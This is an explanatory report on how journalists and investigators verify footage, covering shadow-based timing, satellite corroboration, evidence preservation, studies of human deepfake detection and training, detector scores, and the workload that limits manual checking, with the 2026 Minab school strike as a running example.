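The shadow has this length once in the morning, when it points roughly northwest at this latitude and date, and once in the afternoon, when it points roughly northeast. Investigators can only work out the shadow's direction after matching the scene to a map, so they usually geolocate the video first. Solar noon seldom falls at exactly 12:00 on the clock. In practice, investigators use SunCalc, a website that shows the Sun's position and the direction of shadows for any place, date and time.

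An error in measuring the shadow widens the range of possible times. The table gives the results for the same place and date.

| Shadow length ÷ object height | Solar elevation | Time from solar noon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.3° | 1 h 32 min |
| 0.9 | 48.0° | 1 h 55 min |
| 1.0 | 45.0° | 2 h 14 min |
| 1.1 | 42.3° | 2 h 30 min |
| 1.2 | 39.8° | 2 h 44 min |

If the measurement could be wrong by 10 percent either way, the window is 35 minutes wide, and at 20 percent it is 72 minutes. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a tool that calculates possible places from a known date and time, shows a 20 percent error band on its map for this reason.

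The problem is worse near midday, when the length of a shadow hardly changes. Suppose the measured shadow is 65 percent of the object's height, again with a possible error of 10 percent. The video could then have been filmed at any time within 66 minutes of solar noon. The shadow's direction is more useful at that time of day because it changes quickly.

The date matters even more than the measurement. At the June solstice, a shadow as long as the object's height puts the time 3 hours 21 minutes from solar noon, over an hour further from noon than at the equinox. In late December the Sun never reaches 45 degrees at this latitude, and the shortest shadow, at noon, is about 1.45 times the object's height. So an investigator can't get both the date and the time from the length of one shadow, but can use it to rule out a date. If a video is captioned as filmed at Christmas and a post's shadow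 is only as long as the post is tall, the caption is wrong.

An object and its shadow are easy to measure in a good picture. CyLab's *Shadow analysis #2* uses a photograph of a dustbin 388 pixels high with a shadow 394 pixels long, which puts the sun at an elevation of 44.56 degrees. Most videos don't allow that much precision. prog.world's *Geolocate an image using the Shadow Finder Tool*, a repost of a Bellingcat guide, says that the object and its shadow should be at about a right angle to the camera, on flat ground, with little lens distortion. A shadow that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is, and sloping ground can make a shadow longer or shorter.

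Investigators often use the shadow's direction instead. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) recommends measuring length when the angle is unclear or the picture has too few reference points. In Minab, the angles were usable. Bellingcat estimated that the foreign ministry's video of ten missiles was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30, and that a video of a missile hitting the base, released earlier in March, was filmed between 13:30 and 14:30. The shadows in a video of the smouldering school matched the morning period. Bellingcat concluded that there had probably been two waves of strikes and that the school was damaged before the second. Hour-long windows were precise enough to support that conclusion, but not to show which of two missiles landed first.

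### Comparing the footage with other evidence

A second recording of the same event from a different place is one of the best checks on a video. The foreign ministry also released a clip of three Tomahawk cruise missiles, with added annotations and pauses. One impact in the clip also appears, from a different angle, in the footage from earlier in March. The match supported the clip, even though the ministry had an obvious interest in the story. But the clip did not show the northern part of the base, where the school stood. Bellingcat asked whether a longer version existed and received no reply before publication.

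*Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) points out that it is suspicious if only one video exists of an event with many witnesses. Posts in March claimed that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, but there were no credible reports of it, and the deck lines shown in the posts did not match those in real photographs of the ship. Looking for other videos works less well in a remote place or during an internet shutdown, when a genuine event may have only one.

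Satellite images can confirm damage that a video shows only in part. In Amnesty International's analysis, an image from 4 March shows the western half of the school destroyed and at least 12 structures damaged inside the military compound. Older images show that a wall separated the school from the compound by 2016, a date that a video of the aftermath could not have established.

Investigators can't always get satellite images. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Planet Labs first delayed its images of the Middle East by two weeks. By 6 April it was withholding all of them indefinitely, at the US government's request. Vantor, another large provider, also limited access. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said a delay mainly affects how certain investigators can be early on. Older images still help them locate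 a video, but won't show whether the building in it is damaged.

Satellite images can also be faked. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes manipulated and AI-generated ones circulating during the Iran war. An investigator should get the image from the company that took it, or from someone who got it from that company, instead of relying on a copy in a social media post.

Local knowledge can answer questions that a map can't. After the Minab strike, many social media users doubted that children would have been at school on a Saturday, but journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT explained that Saturday is a school day in Iran. Local knowledge can also help quickly. In 2012, a Syrian colleague at the BBC took about an hour to comment on the video of a man apparently buried alive.

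People who live near an event may know the place well but not know who was responsible. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, examined the Telegram history of a man who described himself as a Minab resident. He had written more than 16,000 messages since May 2022, and in November 2022 he said he lived in the town, long before the strike gave anyone a reason to invent that. His history supports what he wrote about the school and the buildings around it. He also wrote that Israel had carried out the strike, but according to media reports cited by Bellingcat, a preliminary US military investigation found that the strike was probably American.

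### Recording the result

The investigator records a separate answer to each question, with the evidence for it, so that a strong finding about the place does not make a weak one about the cause look certain. The table shows how a record of the Minab strike might have looked at the end of March 2026, using Storyful's grades.

| Question | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | The Shajareh Tayyebeh school; several investigators matched the building to satellite images | Confirmed |
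| Which day? | 28 February; the school was intact that morning, and videos of the damage appeared the same day | Confirmed |
| What time? | 10:45 according to Iranian officials; the other evidence allows 10:23 to 11:49 | Corroborated |
| What caused the damage? | An air strike; the way the roof collapsed points to a hit from above | Corroborated |
| Which weapon hit the school? | A Tomahawk hit the base next door, but no video clearly shows the missile that hit the school | Unconfirmed |

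Some important facts about an event may not be visible in any video. Iranian authorities said the attack had killed 168 people, but Amnesty International could not corroborate the number without access to the site and the families.

A written record also lets other people find mistakes. If it includes the coordinates and the matching features, a reader can open the same satellite image and check the match, which isn't possible if the newsroom only states that it verified the video.

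### When the video may be evidence in court

A court may need to know where and when a video was filmed and who has handled it since an investigator found it. The defence can argue that someone altered the file, and the trial may take place years after the original post has disappeared. The Berkeley Protocol (final edition 2022) therefore adds several duties to the ordinary procedure.

The investigator captures the page as well as the video. Evidence requires at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page with the date and time. The protocol also recommends saving the media file, its metadata and relevant comments, and recording the collector's name, the computer's network address and the exact time.

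The investigator then calculates a hash, a string of characters that software derives from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so if the hashes still match at trial, the file is the one the investigator collected. A matching hash can't show that the video was genuine when it was collected. If an investigator preserved the Hudaydah clip with its false caption, the hash would still match.

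Investigators leave one copy untouched as the evidentiary copy and analyze working copies. They keep a chain of custody, a dated list of everyone who has held the file and what each person did with it. Because storage media wear out, IT experts advise, according to the protocol, keeping at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different location. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court requires digital evidence to come with its chain of custody and the identity of its source.

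Investigators must also be able to explain how they found the video, so they record the search terms and search engines that led to it, though not every result they looked at. The protocol calls for particular care in identifying people. A journalist can reasonably match a roof to a satellite image, but under the protocol, recognising a suspect by face or gait requires a forensic expert.

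## How well do people judge video, and does training help?

Verification starts with someone watching a clip and judging whether it is real. In recent experiments, people judging short clips by eye were right about 60 to 78 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Brief training has improved people's judgement of still pictures, though in one experiment the gain had faded after two weeks. There is little evidence that training works for video.

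Judging a clip by eye is a different skill from investigating it. A viewer who could always spot fabricated or altered video would correctly judge the footage of the 2015 warehouse fire to be genuine, but could still believe the caption that placed it in Tel Aviv. Experiments on human accuracy mostly test whether people can tell if a clip is AI-generated or altered, so their results don't show how often people are fooled by misattributed footage.

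### How accurate are people?

Older research found that people's accuracy in detecting deepfake videos was close to chance. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy for video was 57.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 47.8 to 66.6, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers finished their search for papers in October 2024, before Google and OpenAI released the video generators Veo 3 and Sora 2.

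Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested people on clips from those two generators and a third, Midjourney. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. On average they judged 62.5 percent of the clips correctly, but individual scores ranged from 22 to 100 percent.

The participants had little bias towards answering "real" or "fake", so they misjudged genuine clips about as often as generated ones. If viewers with this accuracy checked 100 clips, ten of them AI-generated, they would catch about six of the ten but also call about 34 of the 90 genuine clips fake.

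Accuracy also depends on the method used to make the fake. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI, graphics or video production. The viewers recognised as fake 79 percent of the clips made by animating a still picture, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written prompt. With only six clips of each kind, a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed the result.

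People tend to judge video more accurately when only part of the picture is fake. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested one group on manipulated YouTube videos of people and another on home videos, filmed mostly on phones, in which software had swapped the person's face. *FakeParts* (2025) covers a wider range of alterations and includes some fully generated clips.

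| Experiment | People | Fakes | Accuracy, real and fake clips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Film, historical and nature scenes, generated or extended | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Fully generated everyday scenes | 62.5% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, YouTube videos | 100 | Manipulated faces | 74.3% |
| *FakeParts* | 80 | Mostly partial alterations | 75.3% |
| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | 100 | Swapped faces | 78.4% |

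A swapped face has to stay in place while the person turns or lifts a cup, which may give viewers more chances to notice a fault. But in the *FakeParts* experiment, people struggled to spot edits in which software had replaced a small area of a real video.

Combining several people's judgments improves accuracy. Each video in the experiments by Postiglione and colleagues had about six ratings. When the researchers combined the ratings, giving more weight to people who did well on other videos, accuracy on the home videos rose from 78 to 93 percent. A newsroom could do something similar by asking a few colleagues to judge a clip before they hear each other's opinions.

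Accuracy in these experiments could be higher or lower than in ordinary viewing. Both Xue and Sarfraz removed the sound, which might have contained clues, and neither gave viewers a caption or an account to check. But the participants knew that they were looking for AI. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 40 people watched one set of clips to understand them and another to decide which were AI-generated. Once people knew that a clip might be generated, they searched it for anomalies. Someone scrolling through a feed probably doesn't do that. Alexios Mantzarlis, a founder of the investigative outlet Indicator Media, says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that people who could recognise a fake if they paused often scroll past and keep the impression it left.

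Confidence is a poor guide to who judges video correctly. On average, the people Xue and colleagues tested predicted their own scores well, expecting to get 62 percent right. But they also thought they would beat about 63 of every 100 Americans, when the average person beats about 50. People who used AI tools more, or rated their own AI literacy higher, tended to be more overconfident. Those who were too certain of their individual answers were more willing to share the clips, although the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused this.

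### Why visual clues go out of date

Extra fingers were once a well-known sign of an AI-generated picture. In a PolitiFact guide from March 2026, Tuquero writes that generators have moved past that mistake and recommends looking for distorted text, inconsistent lighting, oddly quiet backgrounds and unintelligible speech instead. The guide also suggests checking a clip's length, because some generators, including Veo, could then make only eight seconds of video at a time.

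Each of these clues depends on a weakness that developers are trying to remove. The eight-second limit is especially unreliable because a company can raise it in an update, and many genuine eyewitness clips are just as short. Users can also join several short clips, so Tuquero advises checking the length of each segment as well.

A clue may also work for one generator and fail for another. Viewers in the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues could often recognise an animated photograph from its movement, but movement did not help them recognise Veo 3 clips. The designers who made clips for that experiment generated several versions of each and kept the best. Hoaxers can do the same, using published lists of clues to find mistakes.

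Compression can smear a face or make a shop sign unreadable in genuine video too, so a viewer who has learned to distrust smeared faces will reject some real footage.

Clues that can be checked against outside sources should stay useful longer than visual flaws. If a sign is legible, Tuquero suggests looking for the shop or street on Google Maps. A better generator will draw neater letters, but a search can still reveal that the place is invented. This takes more time than judging the clip by eye.

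### Calling genuine footage fake

In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, people wrongly flagged 36 percent of genuine videos overall. This false-positive rate was about 52 percent for footage of natural scenery, which is slightly worse than chance.

In an experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, half the clips were AI-generated, and viewers answered "AI" about 46 percent of the time. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that video was synthetic. The bias appears in the nature scenes but not across the whole experiment. Postiglione and colleagues found the opposite tendency with manipulated faces, where people mostly erred by accepting fakes.

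Genuine images of the dead and injured from the school in Minab met with this kind of disbelief. Investigators had matched the building to satellite images, and fact-checkers and others eventually confirmed the pictures were authentic. By then, Iranian opposition media and accounts run by Iranians abroad had dismissed them as AI-generated or recycled, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told the Reuters Institute. Their reasons included "The lighting is too good" and "it looks like a performance".

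Neither reason is good evidence of fakery, because phones brighten and sharpen pictures automatically, and people at the scene of a disaster may behave in ways that look theatrical to a stranger. The accounts may also have had a political motive, because they opposed the government that was publicising the deaths. AI-generated pictures of the victims were circulating at the time, so anyone who wanted to doubt the real ones could point to the fakes.

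Showing that a picture isn't AI-generated takes much longer than the few seconds needed to claim that it is. Alimardani's team received more requests for forensic examinations than ever. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said that the growing doubt about everything online was slowing investigators down, though fakes had not fundamentally changed how they work.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the benefit a wrongdoer gets from the mere possibility of fakes. A politician caught on camera can say the video is a deepfake, and the claim sounds plausible because deepfakes exist.

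Alimardani also uses the term for the Minab images, although the people she describes as dismissing them had not carried out the strike. Whoever was responsible could still benefit from the doubt. Nobody has measured how many people the dismissals persuaded.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on how people react when a politician calls a true story false. Participants learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some people watched a video of about ten seconds and others read a transcript of the same remarks. Participants then saw either no response or a statement from the politician, written by the researchers, that the story was false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's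 opponents.

The table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with no response. The researchers cite a convention that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| The politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
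| Opponents are behind the story | 0.15 | 0.21 | Not significant | 0.14 |

A false denial helped the politician when people had only read about the scandal. In 2021, it reduced the share of readers who opposed the politician from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. When people had seen the video, three of the four results were not significant. The exception was the 2022 result for blaming opponents. It came from the larger of the two experiments, so a false denial may also help when people have seen the video, but too little for the earlier experiment to detect.

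Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, reached a different conclusion. They argue that participants in the American experiments already knew some of the videos and may have trusted them more for that reason. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

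This result is hard to interpret because the comparison was with an apology. A politician who apologises accepts the evidence of being drunk at work, which could itself lower the ratings. Nobody in the experiment saw the politician stay silent. The researchers estimated that 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people believing that the video was manipulated. Most of the advantage therefore had some other source, perhaps the harm done by the apology.

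The evidence for a liar's dividend is weaker for video than for text, and it may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, when few people had seen a realistic video made from a written prompt. People may now find it easier to believe a claim that a video is a deepfake. Neither team found that one false claim lowered people's general trust in the media, but they did not test what happens when people meet such claims every day.

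### What verification courses teach

Training for journalists mostly teaches them to investigate a video, with checks like those in the Verification Handbook. Wardle wrote in the handbook that no technology could verify a clip with complete certainty and that the human eye was not enough either, so journalists had to combine the two.

Bellingcat teaches geolocation, chronolocation and searching in workshops for journalists and researchers. Amnesty International's Digital Verification Corps trains university students, who then check footage for the organisation's investigations. Reuters and AFP have offered online courses to other journalists. There appear to be no controlled evaluations of whether people who complete these programmes verify videos more accurately.

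Some newsrooms needed training in verification. When the Tow Center interviewed 64 people for a study of broadcasters, very few could name specific checks, such as reading the data stored in a photo file, and the people who decided what to broadcast knew least. One senior editor said colleagues groaned when asked whether they had verified something, because they knew it would take a long time. Training verification staff will not fix that problem if the editors who overrule them have not been trained too.

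Searching online does not always help people who do it badly. Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), found that people who searched online to check misinformation sometimes became more inclined to believe it. A false caption might have the same effect, because if hundreds of accounts have copied it, a hurried searcher will find hundreds of posts that agree with it. Investigators learn to look for the earliest copy instead, but an evaluation of the training would have to show that students remember to do so.

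### Does training improve judgement by eye?

Researchers have run controlled experiments on a narrower kind of training, which teaches people to spot AI-generated or altered media by looking, with mixed results. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1 percent in experiments that tried to improve detection, but some of those experiments gave people software to help them, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) put the figure for faces alone at 62.2 percent in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, and advise caution about whether that is enough to matter in practice. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, also describes mixed results.

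The clearest test on video found that a brief lesson did not directly improve people's judgement. In *The short-term impact of an on-site literacy intervention on discerning deepfake videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and De Seta (2025) gave the lesson to some of their 1,361 participants in Switzerland before showing them ten-second clips. In the United States, however, *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) found that specific tips on how to identify deepfakes improved detection.

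More is known about still pictures. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons with no lesson, using 1,200 Americans:

- a written list of common errors
- the same list with example pictures
- a game of finding the errors
- practice with feedback
- an explanation of how AI makes pictures

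The lessons improved people's ability to recognise AI-generated pictures by up to 13 percentage points. They did not make people worse at recognising real pictures, which participants identified correctly about 84 percent of the time. Two weeks later, the trained participants no longer did significantly better than people who had no lesson.

Other training has made people too suspicious. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which lessons raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. The effect on overall accuracy depends on the proportion of fakes. With equal numbers of real and fake faces, it rises by about 7.5 points. If only one face in ten is fake, it falls by about 2.5 points, because the loss applies to the other nine.

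In 2024, Kamali and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for professionals, although they also used still pictures. Thirty-two US intelligence analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson from an expert and then judged 40 more. The lesson included 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones with ordinary faults, such as poor focus or compression, so that analysts would learn not to treat every fault as a sign of AI.

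One group of analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The researchers report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14 points on real photographs. But they calculated these figures by subtracting one group's change from the other's. Both groups had the lesson, so the subtraction cancels out its effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

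Their published coefficients also allow a direct comparison of the trained and untrained group on the same images:

| Images | Accuracy without the lesson | Accuracy after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI-generated, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI-generated, set B | 77% | 84% |

The average gain was therefore about 5 or 6 points, mostly on AI-generated images. A separate analysis in the paper also supports a modest improvement in telling these images from genuine photographs. The lesson did not make analysts noticeably more suspicious of genuine photographs, but it did little to reduce their suspicion, and they still rejected about a third of these photographs.

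Analysts with no background in digital forensics improved by about 9 points after the lesson, while those with more than a year of experience improved by only 2, a change that could easily be chance. The researchers tested everyone immediately after the lesson, so the study can't show how much the analysts remembered a month later, or whether the lesson would help them with the next generation of image generators.

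### How journalists use detector scores

Journalists who can't judge a video by eye may turn to a detector. To study how they do this, Saniat Sohrawardi and colleagues ran a role-playing exercise inspired by Dungeons & Dragons. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), 24 US journalists worked through invented breaking-news stories and chose how to check the videos. They could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

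Most of the journalists began with their usual methods, such as contacting a source they knew. They tended to try the detector when those methods stalled or time was short. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have serious social or political effects.

A few relied too heavily on the detector, especially when its score matched their first impression. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) adds that this also happened when other checks had been inconclusive. A journalist who already thinks a video is fake may stop checking after a high score, even though a second opinion is most useful when it comes with independent evidence.

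When a detector's score contradicted the other checks, some participants became less certain of work they had already done, and some began to suspect other characters in the story. Suppose a journalist has spoken to the person who filmed a flood and matched the bridge in the video to a map. If a detector then gives the video a 70 percent chance of being AI-generated, the journalist may drop it despite having good reasons to trust it.

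A detector's percentage score looks more precise than it is. Columbia Journalism Review points out that if a detector labels a picture "70 percent human", the journalist still doesn't know which part of the picture somebody altered, or whether the change affects its meaning. Ordinary colour correction with an AI tool might lower the score. To interpret the number, a journalist would need to know which fakes the developers trained the detector on and when they last updated it. Sohrawardi wants developers to tell users about conditions that make a detector unreliable, such as poor lighting or heavy compression, which are both common in eyewitness video.

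People and detectors make different mistakes, so a detector's score can be useful to a person judging a video. In experiments by Postiglione and colleagues, people's mistakes were mostly fakes they missed, while detectors' mistakes were mostly genuine videos they flagged as fake. Combining the two removed all the mistakes that the researchers classed as confident. On the home videos, however, it did not improve overall accuracy, which was 92.4 percent for human ratings combined with detectors and 92.8 percent for combined human ratings alone.

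*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that newsrooms consider an AI-detection score alongside the first post, the metadata and independent reports. This matters most for misattributed video, because a hurried journalist could take a score that correctly shows no sign of AI as support for a false caption.

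## Why does checking by hand not scale?

Checking by hand doesn't scale because each new clip can take hours of skilled work, few people can do that work, and many fact-checking organisations have been cutting staff. A verification desk that can keep up on a quiet day may fall far behind on the first day of a war, when people most want to know which footage is real.

### How many clips need a check?

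YouTube says people upload more than 20 million videos to it a day. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), TikTok users published over 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, which is about 464 million a day. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) independently estimates that users made 269 million posts on 10 April 2024. The estimate is based on nearly every post from one minute of each hour, which the researchers collected by working out how TikTok numbers its posts.

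The collected videos lasted just under 21 seconds on average. At that length, watching one day of TikTok uploads from 2026 would take about 2.7 million hours, or more than 330,000 eight-hour shifts.

Nobody needs to check every video, because very few make a claim about the news. The most common videos in the sample showed people talking to the camera, followed by everyday subjects such as sport and transport. More than half of the posts had no comments. A news organisation that checks 300 clips a day checks about one in every 1.6 million videos uploaded to the two platforms.

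Most clips need no check, so upload figures make the problem look much bigger than it is. But even a tiny share of 464 million daily uploads can be a lot of video. Steel and colleagues found that protest imagery with Palestinian flags made up 0.008 percent of videos. The same share of TikTok's 2026 uploads would be about 37,000 videos a day on one subject. Most of those wouldn't need a check either, but somebody has to find the ones that do. According to the Al Jazeera Journalism Review, there are more hours of online footage of the Syrian conflict than there have been hours of war, so one person watching day and night since it began could not have seen it all.

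A verifier also can't permanently rule out a clip that looks unimportant, because a new caption can make it worth checking later. The 2015 footage of a warehouse fire in China needed no check until years after its upload, when people posted it as an attack on Tel Aviv.

### How long does a check take, and who does it?

Published reports appear to give times only for particular checks, not an average. Toler estimated five minutes for the arrest in Linden, and Tabrizy took half an hour to find a rough position for the Minab school. A Washington Post team spent hours on one video of a fire in Kyiv before identifying the street corner, according to Gulf News' *How journalists figure out if all those Ukraine videos are real*.

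These cases may not be typical, because investigators tend to describe checks that were difficult or instructive. Few would write about a clip they rejected after one reverse image search.

Fact-checkers' output also gives a rough idea of the pace. The organisations that replied to EDMO published 1,525 fact-checking articles in September 2026. If the usual 32 to 38 replied, they averaged 40 to 48 articles each that month, or about three every two days. Many of the articles were about written claims, and the organisations had to write the articles as well as check the claims.

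Most fact-checking teams are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries. Sixty-two percent of the organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 36 percent had five or fewer.

Large broadcasters have more people, but they also receive more material. In 2012, the BBC's hub had 20 staff and received about 3,000 contributions a day. Even if all 20 had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing but check contributions, they would have had just over three minutes for each one.

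### A simple model of the backlog

Suppose that *L* clips needing a check arrive each day, that each check takes *s* hours, and that the analysts on a desk can work *N* hours a day between them. The backlog grows whenever:

*L* × *s* > *N*

Suppose 300 clips arrive each day and each takes two hours to check. The desk would need 600 analyst-hours a day, or 75 eight-hour shifts. Filling those shifts seven days a week would take 105 analysts working five days each, without allowing for holidays or illness. A desk with 20 shifts a day could check 80 clips, and its backlog would grow by 220 a day.

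The answer depends heavily on the time per check, which nobody has measured well. The table keeps the assumption of 300 clips a day.

| Time per check | Analyst-hours needed per day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 25 | About 3 |
| 30 minutes | 150 | About 19 |
| 2 hours | 600 | 75 |
| 5 hours | 1,500 | About 188 |

A real desk receives both easy and hard clips. If 270 of the 300 are old footage that an analyst can reject in five minutes, and the other 30 take five hours each, the desk needs 172.5 hours, or about 22 shifts. The hard clips are a tenth of the clips but take up 87 percent of the time. Finding recycled footage faster would therefore save this desk at most 13 percent of its time.

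The model also treats each check as one block of work, which is too simple. For *Supporting the Use of User Generated Content in Journalistic Practice* (2017), Tolmie, Rouncefield and colleagues observed 15 journalists at a Swiss online news organisation over two weeks in 2014. The journalists checked details when they chose a story, as they wrote it and again when a colleague edited it. Sometimes they returned to a story after publication. An estimate of *s* that counts only the work up to the first verdict will be too low.

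### What makes the load worse

Clips arrive in bursts, and spare capacity on an ordinary day does little to help during one. The EBU reports that within five days of the first strikes on Iran in 2026, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated videos and images in a conflict.

Suppose the desk in the example expands to 80 shifts, giving it 640 hours a day for 600 hours of work. An attack then brings 1,500 clips on one day and 900 on the next, before arrivals return to 300. By the end of the second day the desk has 3,520 hours of unfinished work. If analysts take clips in order, a clip that arrives then will wait five and a half days. The desk has only 40 spare hours a day, so it needs 88 days to clear the backlog. In practice it would abandon most of the backlog, because an answer that arrives weeks later is of little use to a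 news bulletin.

Making a fake can also take far less time than refuting it. Full Fact (2026) warns that synthetic media are becoming cheaper and faster to produce while large platforms have reduced their moderation. If a clip takes five minutes to generate and two hours to check, one person can make enough clips in a working day to occupy 24 checkers for a day. This is a worst case, since checkers can ignore a fake that hardly anyone has seen.

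Reposting old footage is even quicker, but checkers can sometimes reuse their earlier work. Sam Dubberley, then at Eyewitness Media Hub, said in *What would an automated future look like for verification in the newsroom?* that the same content came back at every major event. A checker who recognises footage of the 2015 warehouse fire can reject it in minutes, but has no earlier verdict to reuse for a newly generated video of a fire.

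#### Languages and regions

An editor can't simply reassign analysts to whichever event is producing footage, because someone who knows Syrian accents and uniforms may be of little help with a flood in Nepal. When the Tow Center studied broadcasters, some had only one person on their special desks for footage from the public. The desks concentrated on Syria and, increasingly, Egypt, and often employed Arabic speakers for their language skills and local knowledge.

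Dividing the work by language means that clips can pile up for one specialist while another has little to do. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a single analyst can start on a clip:

average wait = *s* × *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is *L* × *s* ÷ *N*, the share of the analyst's time spent on checks. The formula assumes that clips arrive at random, that some checks take much longer than others and that the desk never closes.

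If ten specialists each have a separate queue, are busy 90 percent of the time and need two hours for an average check, the average wait is 2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 18 hours. If any of the ten could take any clip, the average wait for the same number of clips would be about 80 minutes, according to the corresponding formula for a shared queue.

#### Missing satellite images

Restrictions on satellite images can leave a check unfinished no matter how many people work on it. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that the limits on images of the Middle East had significantly delayed verification. An analyst can work on something else in the meantime, but has to go back over the clip and the evidence when an image becomes available.

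#### Genuine footage that people doubt

Checkers also have to verify genuine clips that are falsely called fake, as happened with the pictures from Minab. The workload has grown. WITNESS has received a record number of requests for forensic help, and work at Human Rights Watch has slowed, but neither organisation gave the Reuters Institute figures for the increase. Dubberley, now at Human Rights Watch, said his investigators could identify obvious fakes quickly but had more false material to sort through.

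Checks can also take longer when any part of a clip might be artificial. Investigators who preserve footage for a court now have to establish whether somebody generated or manipulated it, as well as where and when it was filmed. One part of a file may be real and another artificial. For example, Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which the Israeli prime minister appeared to address Iranians in Farsi. The verification team at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real but the voice was AI-generated, according to the EBU.

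### How newsrooms ration the work

#### Triage

Triage means choosing which videos to check first, and which not to check at all. *How CNN geolocates and verifies social media footage from Ukraine*, by Mezzofiore and Polglase, describes how CNN used several tools to filter posts before choosing clips to verify. CNN also followed lists of Twitter accounts that included local video aggregators and open-source experts.

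A list like this saves time but favours people the newsroom already knows, so editors may never see an important clip from a witness with 12 followers. If they wait until a clip is popular, they avoid spending hours checking something few people have seen, but by then many people will have watched it with any false caption it carries.

Whether a clip gets checked can also depend on how much other news there is that day. The Swiss journalists whom Tolmie and colleagues observed considered stories on quiet days that they would have rejected on busy ones. Among the organisations surveyed by the International Fact-Checking Network, the share that covered climate science fell from 75 percent in 2024 to 56 percent in 2025, and the share covering each of the other listed topics also fell. The network could not tell whether teams were doing less work overall or had deliberately narrowed their coverage.

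#### Relying on the agencies

When a news agency checks a clip, hundreds of newsrooms can use the result. Most newsrooms in the Tow Center study, which dates from the early years of the Syrian war, did no further checks of their own. One foreign editor explained that rechecking one agency video would mean having to recheck every story the agency sent.

If an agency makes a mistake, every client may repeat it. Many newsrooms knew too little about verification to question agencies about their checks. But some European public broadcasters rechecked agency footage, on the principle that a newsroom cannot outsource verification.

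Other newsrooms broadcast footage before they had finished checking it. Staff told the Tow Center they felt pressure to do this when a competitor was already showing the clip. The newsrooms often added a disclaimer that they could not independently verify the pictures, which some regarded as a kind of insurance. The Associated Press had stopped using the disclaimer, and it had done little to protect the BBC over the Houla photograph.

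#### Sharing the work

If ten newsrooms each spend two hours on the same clip, they use 20 hours to get one answer. A shared desk could check it in two, leaving up to 18 hours for other clips. Members of the Eurovision News Spotlight network worked together this way to locate the school in Minab. Sharing also lets a newsroom get help with languages its own staff don't speak.

The share of fact-checkers who collaborate at least once a month rose from 35 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network.

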